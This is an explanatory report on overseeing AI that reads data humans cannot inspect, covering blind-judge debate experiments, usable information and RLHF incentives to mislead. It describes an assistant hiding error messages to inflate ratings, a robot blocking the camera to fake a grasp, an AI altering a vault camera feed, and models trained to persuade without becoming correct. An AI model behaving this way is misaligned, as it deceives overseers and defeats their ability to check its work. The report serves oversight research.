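# Blind judges as a model for overseeing AI that reads data humans cannot inspect

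## The question and the terms it needs

In AI safety research, a blind judge is a person or model that must settle a question without seeing the data that the right answer depends on. The data is often an image, and the judge has only other models' statements about it. Researchers run experiments with blind judges to learn how people can supervise AI systems whose inputs they cannot check themselves.

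Suppose an AI system at a nuclear power plant reads several thousand sensor channels (temperatures, pressures, flow rates, vibrations) and reports that the plant is safe. The operator on shift is the overseer, the person responsible for checking the AI's work. The operator can read the report in a few seconds but cannot follow that many channels as they change, so they can only judge whether the report sounds right.

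Real plants have not gone this far. Lindquist and Eriksson (2026), in *Uses for big data in the Nordic nuclear power plants*, found that engineers at Ringhals in Sweden and TVO in Finland still do most of their data analysis by hand, with tools such as Excel and MATLAB. At the Canadian operator Bruce Power and at two petrochemical companies, software already detects anomalies or makes forecasts, but staff make the decisions. Some research is moving closer to the imagined case. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an experimental facility with a language model between the sensors and the operators. Software gathers the measurements into a description of the facility's state, and the model answers operators' typed questions in plain language.

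The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* (2026) summarises an exercise in which regulators, industry and technologists considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors live plant data for anomalies. They concluded that explanations from the AI are not enough where the safety stakes are high. One of their suggestions, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), was to corroborate the AI's output with fixed rules or physics models. Such a check gives the overseer evidence that does not come from the AI. In harder cases, the overseer has no such evidence, or only poor evidence.

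### How a wrong belief becomes a wrong reward

An operator who believes a false report may keep a plant running when it should stop. The same mistake does further harm if the operator's verdicts also train the AI.

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two samples of a model's behaviour and pick the better one, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the model learns to behave in ways that earn a high reward. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. A robot in the same project was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object instead. Evaluators mistook this for a successful grasp and rewarded it. OpenAI dealt with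 this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. It could do this because the developers had spotted the trick and were able to improve the view.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics. The usual model of human feedback gives the probability that a person prefers outcome *s* to outcome *s′* as

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))).

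Here G is the true worth of an outcome, β measures how reliably the person picks the better of two outcomes, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that the person sees everything that happened, an assumption Lang and colleagues drop. Their evaluator sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the two outcomes' expected worth under that belief. If developers still train the model as though the evaluator had seen everything, the model learns to maximise how good its work looks.

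Lang and colleagues' simplest example is an AI assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user never sees them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system is worth 0. A user who sees an error message knows that the installation failed and scores it −5. A user who sees no message thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the expected score is −0.5. If the installation fails, hiding the failure therefore earns the assistant 4.5 points more than showing it. Lang and colleagues call behaviour that makes people overestimate a model's results in this way deceptive inflation.

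Lang and colleagues note, as a qualification, that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the model behaves could give correct feedback without observing anything, by working out how well such a model does on average. They call this case unrealistic, and it is, but it implies that the fault lies in the evaluator's false belief. Missing data does harm by leaving room for that belief. A blind judge with sound expectations about the models it listens to may therefore need less data than one without them.

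Rewarding only answers that developers know to be correct does not solve the problem, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about rainfall against the measurements, but not its answers about sunshine, which the station does not record, so no reward can depend directly on whether the sun shone. Sunshine is a latent variable for the developers, meaning a fact about the world that they do not observe. The model might learn to answer every question honestly, or to give whatever answer the developers would rate as true. These two policies give the same answers to questions that the developers rate correctly, and may differ only on the others. Friedl and colleagues prove that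 no training method based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce the honest policy, even if all the feedback is correct. This result does not imply that honest models are rare.

### Supervising a model that knows more

Work on this problem is generally called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or criticism, in ways that remain effective once the models reach and pass human-level performance. For example, a manager needs scalable oversight when they must approve software from an AI that programs better than anyone in the office.

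In oversight experiments, the judge is the person or model that plays the overseer. In this report, "informed model" means the AI that has the data and tells the judge about it. Studies often arrange the conversation between them in one of two ways.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the judge picks one. At the plant, one model might argue that a pump is overheating and the other that the pump's temperature sensor has failed. Each would attack the other's evidence while the operator listens. Debate is meant to expose enough of each side's merits and flaws for a judge less able than the models to choose correctly.

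In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The operator would hear only the case for a failed sensor, and would have to find the weak points in that case alone. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always accepted its answer would score 50%. They did this to imitate a bad case in which people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Other experimenters let the consultant argue for the answer it would have given anyway, so a judge who trusts it scores higher when the model is usually right. Accuracy figures for "consultancy" from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

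All such figures depend on ground truth, the correct answers that the experimenter holds and the judge does not see. For QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that many of these studies use, three to five people with no time limit settled the correct answer to each question. Researchers can then count how often a judge's verdict matches that answer. They turn to experiments because the plant operator has no answer key.

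### Three real situations and two stand-ins

Overseers can lack access to the facts in different ways. This report uses three real situations to test what we can learn from blind-judge experiments.

- **A camera feed that may show something false.** Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and could alter the camera, so that a person watching the screen would see a safe diamond whatever had become of the real one.
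- **Records too long to read.** An AI agent may leave logs of many thousands of lines. The overseer can open any page of them, but has no time to open them all.
- **Data that people can open but not interpret.** Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that measures its surroundings with lasers and streams the resulting clouds of points to its human operator. The operator has exactly the data that the AI has, and can make nothing of it.

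The power plant could involve all three at once. It has too many channels to read, some of them may mean little to the person on shift, and a faulty or altered sensor can show a normal value when the true one is dangerous. From here on, "access gap" means that the informed model has data the overseer lacks, and "interpretation gap" means that the overseer can open the data but learns little or nothing from it.

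One of the two main stand-ins that experimenters use for these overseers is the blind judge. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had pairs of models that can read both images and text argue over questions about images on which the two disagreed. A text-only model then chose an answer from the transcript and each side's written description of the image, without receiving the image. Some researchers call this kind of difference between the judge and the models a modality gap, which here means that the judge lacks an input channel the models have. In machine learning, the phrase also refers to the separation between image and text embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a model represents its inputs). Experimenters can create the same arrangement with text by giving an article to the debaters but not to the judge. Kenton and colleagues regard that as a limited test,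 because they expect future AI to exceed people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to information.

The other stand-in is sandwiching, in which the judge is less able rather than less informed. The experimenter picks a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people must then get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only score the result at the end. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. If a task has known answers, the experimenter can use those to score the result instead of experts.

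### What has to carry over

External validity is the extent to which an experiment's result holds outside the experiment. Even a flawless drug trial on healthy twenty-year-olds can be weak evidence of how the drug affects people of eighty. External validity is also at issue in oversight research, in a dispute over an experiment that in effect included a blind judge.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. People with access to the story then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. After training, they approved of the model's answers more often, by 9.4 percentage points in one version of the experiment and 6.0 in another, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues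 concluded that ordinary training had made the model better at convincing people without improving its performance on the task.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and objected that the reward model, the program that scored answers during training, never received the story, although the people in the study did. It received the question, the two possible answers and the argument from the model being trained, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The code also cut the stories given to the model being trained so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

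Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the training with a newer model and gave the story to both sides. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while correctness falls. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story, accuracy fell back almost to chance, yet reward hacking did not return. Withholding the story therefore stopped the model from learning to answer correctly, but it cannot be the whole reason why the original model's reward rose while its correctness fell. They did not repeat the trials with people, and they accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

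In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues wrote that they had left out the story on purpose, to simulate people who lack the time to check a long article. This is a claim about external validity, since it assumes that a judge without the story can represent a reader who is short of time. The claim is open to doubt because a reader with three minutes can look up one passage and may catch an invented quotation, which a judge without the story cannot do. The possibility of such a check also gives a model some incentive not to invent quotations.

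The main question for this subject is which findings about blind judges should change what we believe about human overseers. Nearly every result raises it. Suppose a text-only judge picks the right answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy. To expect the same of the plant operator, we have to assume that the operator lacks roughly what the judge lacked and weighs arguments in roughly the same way. We also have to assume that the models at the plant would argue as the models in the experiment did, even if they had been rewarded in training for persuading the operator. Each assumption can fail while the others hold, and a finding may depend on only one of them.

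## Missing the data and failing to interpret it

Withholding an image from a judge exactly recreates an access gap. The same judge can also represent an overseer with an interpretation gap, but only if having the data doesn't help the overseer at all.

### Observable and latent facts

Friedl and colleagues draw these situations as causal influence diagrams, which consist of variables joined by arrows. Some variables are facts about the world, some are decisions, and some are the scores that training tries to raise. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow into a decision means that whoever makes the decision has that information at the time. A variable is observable at a decision if an arrow runs directly from it to that decision, and latent otherwise. The same fact can therefore be latent for one party and observable for another.

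The historical example is Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers noticed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. Neptune was still latent for them, even though they had a good estimate of its position. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle found it through a telescope in Berlin, about one degree from the calculated position. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision, and this arrow is missing for the other astronomers.

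The drone that streams its laser measurements to an operator is a different case. Both the drone and the operator have only the measurements, so the true shape of an obstacle is latent for both, and the same arrows run into both decisions. The drone guesses the shape better because it has learned how shapes produce patterns of points.

With an overseer who hears the AI's report and then gives a verdict, the two gaps look like this:

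- **Access gap:** fact → data → AI's report → overseer's verdict.
- **Interpretation gap:** the same chain, with one more arrow from the data straight to the overseer's verdict.

The extra arrow may not help the overseer, because a diagram's arrows show what information each party has but not whether they can use it. Friedl and colleagues account for this by giving each party its own model of the world, which may be wrong. They give the example of two football referees who must call offside from their linesmen's reports. One has linesmen who are right 99% of the time. He makes a bad call when they are wrong, but nobody with the same reports could have done better. The other has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks they have taken bribes. His model has no arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's reports, so he ignores reports that would have given him the correct call. The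 drone operator is in a similar position because, as far as they can tell, the points on the screen could have come from anything.

Friedl and colleagues assume that everyone makes the best possible use of the model they have, and set aside people or machines that lack the computing power to do so. This leaves out a lot that matters for oversight. An operator may understand how pumps and sensors behave but be unable to work through several thousand channels before the end of the shift.

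Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, draw much the same distinction in their study of human feedback. Their example of an interpretation gap is a person who can see an entire attempted proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. Their mathematical model represents both gaps through the features the person believes the AI's work has, and the rating depends only on that belief. This supports using blind judges as stand-ins. If a judge without the data and an overseer who cannot read it have the same beliefs and want the same things, they give the same ratings, and a model trained on those ratings learns the same thing from either of them. However, it is difficult to know when their beliefs will be the same.

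### How much of the data an overseer can use

Claude Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much information one variable contains about another, does not depend on the reader's abilities. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans by Shannon's measure, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information for a reader limited to a specified set of prediction rules.

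Let Y be the fact in question, X the data, and V the set of rules that the overseer is able to apply. Each rule takes the data and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. Its penalty in a given case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. A rule that gave the truth a probability of 50% has a penalty of 1 bit, and a rule that was certain and right has a penalty of 0. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that rules in V can achieve with the data, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest they can achieve without it. Usable information is the difference:

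I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure. It is zero if X and Y are independent. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the data, a condition they call optional ignorance.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a pump at the power plant is overheating. Without data, the best anyone can do is say "50%" every time, for an average penalty of 1 bit. An informed model reads the sensor stream and gets the answer right 95% of the time, whichever answer is true. Its average penalty is about 0.29 bits, so it gains about 0.71 bits from the stream. An operator who cannot interpret the stream must still say "50%", so the stream contains zero usable information for that operator.

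A blind judge also gets no information directly from the data, however able it is, because it never receives the data. In this sense it is equivalent to a judge that has the data but cannot interpret it, and both must rely on the informed model's account of the data.

An access gap closes only when someone supplies the missing data, whereas an interpretation gap can shrink without new data. In Shannon's theory, processing data can never increase the information it contains about anything else. Xu and colleagues show that processing can, however, increase usable information. For example, a decrypted message is far more useful to a human reader than the encrypted one, although decryption adds nothing new.

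An experiment with laser scans shows how much processing can help people interpret data, and also that the drone example is simplified. In *LATTE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked nine volunteers to draw boxes around objects, such as cars, in laser scans taken from a moving vehicle. The volunteers marked only objects they felt confident about. When they saw only the laser points, 69.9% of their boxes matched an expert's. The figure rose to 83.9% when software recognised objects in a matching camera picture and highlighted them among the points. With two further aids, one that followed objects from scan to scan and one that drew a box from a single click, it reached 93.5%, and the average time per object fell from 9.5 seconds to 1.5.

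People can also label such data at scale. For *SemanticKITTI* (2019), Behley, Garbade and colleagues had annotators assign every point in more than 43,000 scans to one of 28 classes. They labeled many scans at once, overlaid so that shapes stood out. This took over 1,700 hours, or a little more than two minutes per scan. A drone operator in mid-flight does not have two minutes, so laser points may be useless to the operator but usable by an auditor the next day. V therefore has to describe a particular overseer, including their tools and deadline.

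The improvement in *LATTE* came partly from a camera, which provided additional data, and partly from software that did some of the interpreting. An overseer who relies on such software has to trust it. The informed model's report is also a processed version of the data, and in principle it could make the data understandable to the overseer, as decryption does with a coded message. But that depends on the model's honesty, which is what the overseer is trying to check.

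The more recent *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, without fixing a question in advance. An overseer usually has a definite question, such as whether the pump is overheating, so the earlier measure fits this problem better.

### Data that becomes useful once the model has spoken

Even if an overseer can get no usable information from the data alone, a blind judge is not quite guaranteed to be a good match for that overseer. The overseer also has the model's report, which can make the data usable.

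An overseer might have a log of 10,000 lines, one of which records whether a backup succeeded. Success and failure are equally likely, the line could be anywhere, and the overseer has time to read only 100 lines and no way to search. They have a 1% chance of finding the right line, so the log gives them about 0.01 bits of usable information. The model then reports that the answer is on line 7,312. The line number doesn't reveal whether the backup succeeded, but the overseer can now read that line and gain a full bit.

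Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the formula for this. They were studying how language models represent grammar, and wanted to know what one source of information adds for a reader who already has another. If R is the model's report, the usable information that the data adds to it is

I_V(X→Y|R) = H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|R, X).

A blind judge is a faithful stand-in only for an overseer who can't use the data even after the model has told them where to look and what they should find. An overseer with a long log can nearly always use it once they have that guidance. An overseer facing a stream of numbers they can't interpret may still be unable to use it, unless the model's report translates some of the numbers into a claim they can test.

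The match also requires the judge and the overseer to be equally good at using the report. A language model that hasn't been shown an image can still follow an argument about whether the car in it is red or blue, because people describe cars in ordinary language. A person who cannot read vibration data may also struggle to follow an argument about it, because the terms mean little to them. In that case the overseer is worse off than the blind judge, and an experiment with the judge will make oversight look easier than it is.

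This gives some support to Kenton and colleagues' reservation about experiments in which the judge lacks only information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats that reservation. Its debater stayed the same throughout, so differences in the size of the gap came entirely from the choice of judge. The researchers used each type of judge's accuracy before the debate as one sign of its ability. An experimenter who only hides the data has no such range to explore, because every judge is equally cut off from the data, though some may reason better than others about what they hear.

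### What a partial check is worth

Return to the pump, with the same 50% prior and the same informed model, which reads the sensor stream correctly 95% of the time. Suppose it reports its reading honestly in 80% of cases and states the opposite in the other 20%. The operator always believes it. They are right when the model reads the stream correctly and reports honestly, and also when it misreads the stream and then inverts its mistake:

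0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77.

The operator is right 77% of the time whether or not the stream is on their screen, because they don't use it. A blind judge who always believed the same model would also score 77%, so the experiment's result would carry over exactly to the plant. The model gets about 0.71 bits of information from the stream, but its report conveys only about 0.22 bits.

Now suppose that the model must cite the readings on which it bases its claim, and that the operator can look them up. The operator still cannot interpret the stream as a whole, but some citations plainly fail to support the claim. In this way they catch 30% of the inverted reports, and they reverse their verdict in those cases. Honest reports contribute 0.76 to their accuracy, as before. Inverted reports now contribute

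0.20 × (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.064,

and the total is 82.4%. The blind judge receives the same report with the same citations and cannot look any of them up, so its accuracy stays at 77%. An experimenter who took the blind judge as a model of this operator would underestimate the operator by 5.4 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the operator never reverses an honest report by mistake. If they catch a share *c* of the inverted reports and wrongly reverse a share *f* of the honest ones, their accuracy is

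0.77 + 0.18*c* − 0.72*f*.

The error rate on honest reports counts four times as much because honest reports are four times as common. With *c* at 30%, the operator does worse than the blind judge if they wrongly reverse more than 7.5% of the honest reports. An overseer can therefore do worse with data they half understand than with no data. Usable information cannot fall below zero, but only because its definition assumes that overseers use the best rule available to them, which real people often do not.

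The example also fixes the model's honesty at 80%. In training, a model might invert fewer reports if the operator sometimes caught it, or it might learn to invert only those that rest on readings the operator cannot understand. The 77% is what a judge can achieve with the report alone. A judge who can question the model, or hear a second model argue against it, may do better without seeing any data, which is the reason for testing debate on blind judges.

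Some judges in published experiments are not completely blind in this sense. When Kenton and colleagues hid an article from the judge, they also provided a tool that verified whether a passage quoted by a debater appeared in the article. The tool exposes an invented quotation but does not reveal that a debater left out the sentence just before a genuine one. Those judges' accuracy was measured with this check available, so it would be a mistake to apply it to an overseer who cannot check anything, such as a judge who has only two models' descriptions of a picture.

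### Data that may be false

So far the only doubt has been about the model's account of the data, but the data itself can be wrong even when the overseer understands it perfectly well. Friedl and colleagues mention a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". People who use the station's reports still receive the reading, but the wind no longer affects it. Those who know about the fault will ignore the gauge, while the rest will be confidently wrong on every windy day.

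The camera in Christiano and colleagues' vault poses a worse version of the same problem, because the AI can choose when the picture is false. The overseer receives the feed and can easily interpret it, but cannot follow the AI's complicated sequence of actions, which might have included putting a false image in front of the lens.

False data can leave an overseer worse off than a judge with no data. Suppose the diamond is as likely to be gone as to be safe, and 99% of pictures showing a diamond are genuine in ordinary conditions. An overseer who sees a diamond will then be 99% sure it is safe. If it is in fact gone, their penalty is about 6.6 bits, against 1 bit for a blind judge who said "50%". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same measure of information and points out that it can be negative for a single case, meaning the predictor would have done better to ignore the data.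 Across ordinary cases, the camera is still well worth having. But if the AI alters the picture every time the diamond disappears, the screen always shows a diamond, so the feed carries no information about whether the diamond is safe. The overseer, still relying on what held in ordinary conditions, remains 99% sure that it is.

Long records can also mislead. Lang and colleagues treat an overseer who lacks the time to evaluate everything a model did as one who observes only part of it, although such an overseer can usually open any page. The installation assistant in their example can hide error messages from the user. In a variant, it clutters the output with needlessly detailed logs. This is an example of what they call overjustification, in which the model accepts a worse result to make a better impression. So the AI may influence both what the record contains and how long it is.

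The table below sorts the three real situations by these differences, with the blind judge added for comparison.

| Situation | Does the overseer have the data? | Can they interpret it? | May the data be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera feed in the vault | Yes, but they cannot inspect the room itself | Yes, though they cannot follow the AI's actions | Yes, and the AI may decide when |
| Records too long to read | They can open any part, but have time for only a few | Usually, one page at a time | Possibly, if the AI can hide or alter entries |
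| Data that people cannot interpret | Yes | Little or not at all, without tools | Possibly, if a sensor fails or someone tampers with it |
| Blind judge in an image experiment | No | The question does not arise | Normally no, but the models' statements about it may be |

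## How a judge without the image reaches a verdict

A judge who never sees an image can still reject some false claims about it, because a false claim may conflict with another claim, common sense or something the judge already knows. In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) ran thousands of debates in which the judge had only these checks to rely on. This section follows the published version, which has the same results on debate and consultancy as the preprint but different results on training.

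### The debate, step by step

The debaters were four open vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. All four answered questions from three benchmarks. MME has 2,374 yes/no questions, mostly about what a picture shows. MMMU supplied 847 multiple-choice questions on college subjects. MathVista supplied another 540, which test mathematical reasoning about charts, diagrams and other figures. Whenever two models gave different answers, each defended its own. The six possible pairs produced about 8,700 disagreements.

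A debate went as follows.

1. Each model wrote a description of the image.
2. In the first round, each listed relevant observations, called premises, and argued from them to its answer. Its instructions said that the judge could not see the image.
3. In the second round, each read the first round and rebutted its opponent.
4. A text-only judge scored the premises from 1 to 3 on three scales. Relevance meant that a premise bore on the answer. Acceptability meant that it made sense and fitted the debater's other premises. Credibility meant that it was detailed and seemed to come from the image itself.
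5. The judge kept the premises with top marks on all three scales and compared them with the same debater's description. A premise could add to the description but not contradict it.
6. The judge explained which answer was more likely and gave a verdict. On multiple-choice questions it could pick an answer that neither debater had defended.

In the consultancy version, the judge questioned one model for two rounds while that model defended its own answer. In debates over hidden texts, the judge can often rely on verified quotations. Here the judge had no equivalent and could only compare each model's statements with other statements. This weakens the credibility scale, because detailed answers score higher and a model can easily invent detail.

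### Which false claims the judge can catch

In one verdict that Adhikari and Lapata print, the question was whether a picture of vehicles contained fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. Debater A argued for "yes" because there were two grey cars and one minivan, which is a reason to answer "no". A's description mentioned clouds and sky but no vehicles. Debater B said that one of the two grey objects was a tandem bicycle and the other was the minivan, which made one car and one minivan. B's description included the bicycle.

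The judge ruled for B, largely because A's premises did not fit A's description. It never pointed out that two is not less than one. It also did not strictly follow its own scoring procedure, since it gave B's premises only a 2 for acceptability and then said they scored high on everything.

Suppose B was right about the picture. The table shows other things A might have said, to illustrate what such a judge can and cannot catch.

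| A's false claim | B's account | What the judge can work out |
|---|---|---|
| There are two grey cars and one minivan, so there are fewer cars | One of each | A's conclusion does not follow from A's own count |
| There are one grey car and two minivans, after a description of an empty sky | One of each | A's argument conflicts with A's description |
| There are one grey car and two minivans, and the minivans are resting on a cloud | One of each | A's claim is implausible |
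| There are one grey car and two minivans, with a matching description | One of each | Somebody is wrong, but the judge cannot tell who |
| The same | The same | Nothing looks wrong, and no debate takes place |

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give a formal version of this limit. Let *w* be the hidden material, *y* the answer under review, and *a*(*y*, *w*) the correct verdict on that answer. Let *h*(*w*) be whatever the judge has that depends on the hidden material. The judge can be right in every case only if

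*h*(*w*) = *h*(*w′*) implies *a*(*y*, *w*) = *a*(*y*, *w′*) for every *y*.

If two pictures call for different verdicts, the judge must receive something different for each. In a debate, the judge receives *h*(*w*), which is the transcript and the two descriptions. The fourth row of the table fails this condition because the same transcript could come from a picture with two minivans in which B had miscounted.

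Inconsistency also tells a judge little when both debaters contradict themselves. In another printed debate, the models disagreed about whether New Jersey or Georgia had the higher value on a map of hospital beds in the United States, where darker shades meant more beds. Debater A said in the first round that Georgia was darker and in the second that New Jersey was, while Debater B did the reverse.

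### Accuracy before and after the exchange

The figures below are percentages of correct answers, counting only questions on which the named model disagreed with another.

| Model | Its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 | 12.8 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 | 3.3 |
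| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 0.6 |

The jump from 30.7 to 59.3 happened mostly because the judge often sided with Molmo-O's opponent, and it does not mean that Molmo-O learned anything. A coin toss between the two debaters is a fairer baseline. The four models' own answers were right about 42% of the time on average, and two models that disagree cannot both be right, so one of the two debaters was right in roughly 84% of cases. A coin toss would therefore score about 42%, and a judge who always recognised the right answer would score about 84%. The actual judge scored about 59%, clearly beating chance but achieving less than half of the possible improvement over it.

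The advantage of debate over consultancy also depends on the consultant. Debate is 12.8 points better when the consultant is Molmo-O, but only 0.6 points better when it is Qwen2.5-VL. An overseer who already knows which model is best can question that model alone and get nearly the same accuracy as debate.

In some cases the overseer would do better still by trusting the stronger model. Adhikari and Lapata report that results got worse under both methods when one model was far stronger than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, and the reported accuracy figures imply that Qwen2.5-VL was right in just over 70% of this pair's disagreements. The judge did not know either model's record. This fits Lang and colleagues' point that sound expectations about a model can partly make up for missing data.

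Adhikari and Lapata also compared how often each model convinced the judge (its win rate) with how often it was right (its accuracy). They call a model "deceptive" if its win rate is higher than its accuracy, though the label implies no intent. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL met this definition. In debate, win rates stayed close to accuracy overall, although LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate.

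Part of this contrast comes from the format. Two opponents cannot both win a debate, so their win rates average at most 50%, not far above their average accuracy of 42%. In consultancy, the judge can accept both models' answers because each is argued in a separate conversation. Debate forces the judge to reject at least one answer, which is useful to an overseer but does not show that the judge has become better at recognising bad arguments.

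### Questions that need no image

The judge's own knowledge is the hardest cue to account for. Adhikari and Lapata do not report how often the judge was right when it had only the question and the possible answers, or when it had the two descriptions but no debate. Without those figures, we can't tell how much of the 59% came from the arguments.

One of the sample questions from MMMU is how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen. A judge who knows the formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can answer without the image. The answer is four, because there isn't enough carbon or oxygen for a fifth molecule.

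In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove questions that could be answered without the image. They gave MMMU's questions, without the images, to four text-only models ten times each, and discarded any question that at least three of the models usually got right. One example had a cartoon figure representing the Grange and asked which group had supported the Grange most strongly. Llama 3 identified the Grange as a farmers' organisation and chose "Western farmers". The researchers also raised the number of options from four to ten to make guessing harder.

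Text-only models can still answer some image benchmark questions without the images. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, the large text-only model from which Adhikari and Lapata's judge was distilled. Without images, R1 scored 36.8% on MMMU-Pro, where random choice gives about 13%. On the original MMMU it scored 54.8%, slightly more than the 54.0% that Qwen2.5-VL, one of the debaters, scored with the images. The images mattered far more on MathVista, where R1 scored 37.1% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 65.1%.

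The judge is smaller than R1, and the questions that divide two models are probably harder than average, so R1's scores are not estimates of the judge's. R1's scores do make MMMU a poor benchmark for detecting the effect of debate, yet Adhikari and Lapata single it out as one where the judge added significant value.

Newer models depend even less on the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy. This overstates what they can work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 80% with images and 60% without keeps three quarters of its accuracy, but guessing alone would score 25% on four-option questions.

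Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared, as well as the average radiologist, by exploiting patterns in the questions. Blind accuracy also depends on the instructions. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when the prompt implied that there was one. The judge in the debates knew it had not seen the image, so its blind accuracy may be lower than such benchmark results suggest.

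The same pattern appears in other languages. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, models still averaged 51.5% without the images, about 21 points lower than with them, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 64% without them.

Researchers can write questions that need the image. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), they gave GPT-6 Astra 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. It passed 67 of them at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. When asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, the model said a flash flood or mudflow, which the wording of the question already suggested, and cited uprooted trees and broken logs that it had never seen. Debates on tasks like these would show much more clearly what a blind judge learns from the debaters.

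### An able judge and honest debaters

The judge in this experiment was probably better at reasoning than the debaters, whereas people who oversee advanced AI may be less capable than the system they are checking. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a text-only reasoning model with more than four times as many parameters as any debater. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the judge's scores as 62.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 94.3% on the mathematics test MATH-500. The abstract of Adhikari and Lapata's preprint called the judge "weaker". The published abstract uses the more accurate "blind" instead, but the published conclusion still uses both words.

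A good reasoner can improve on a small vision model's answers without any debate. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL write a caption and a tentative solution for each problem, then passed both to the text-only model Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by about 7 points over Qwen2.5-VL alone.

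Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer a text-only model's questions about images. With R1 as the text-only model, the pair scored 67.4% on MMMU, more than 12 points better than either model alone. The judge may have outperformed the debaters partly for the same reason, with a weak model supplying the visual facts and a stronger one doing the reasoning. An overseer who reasons less well than the AI could not expect that benefit.

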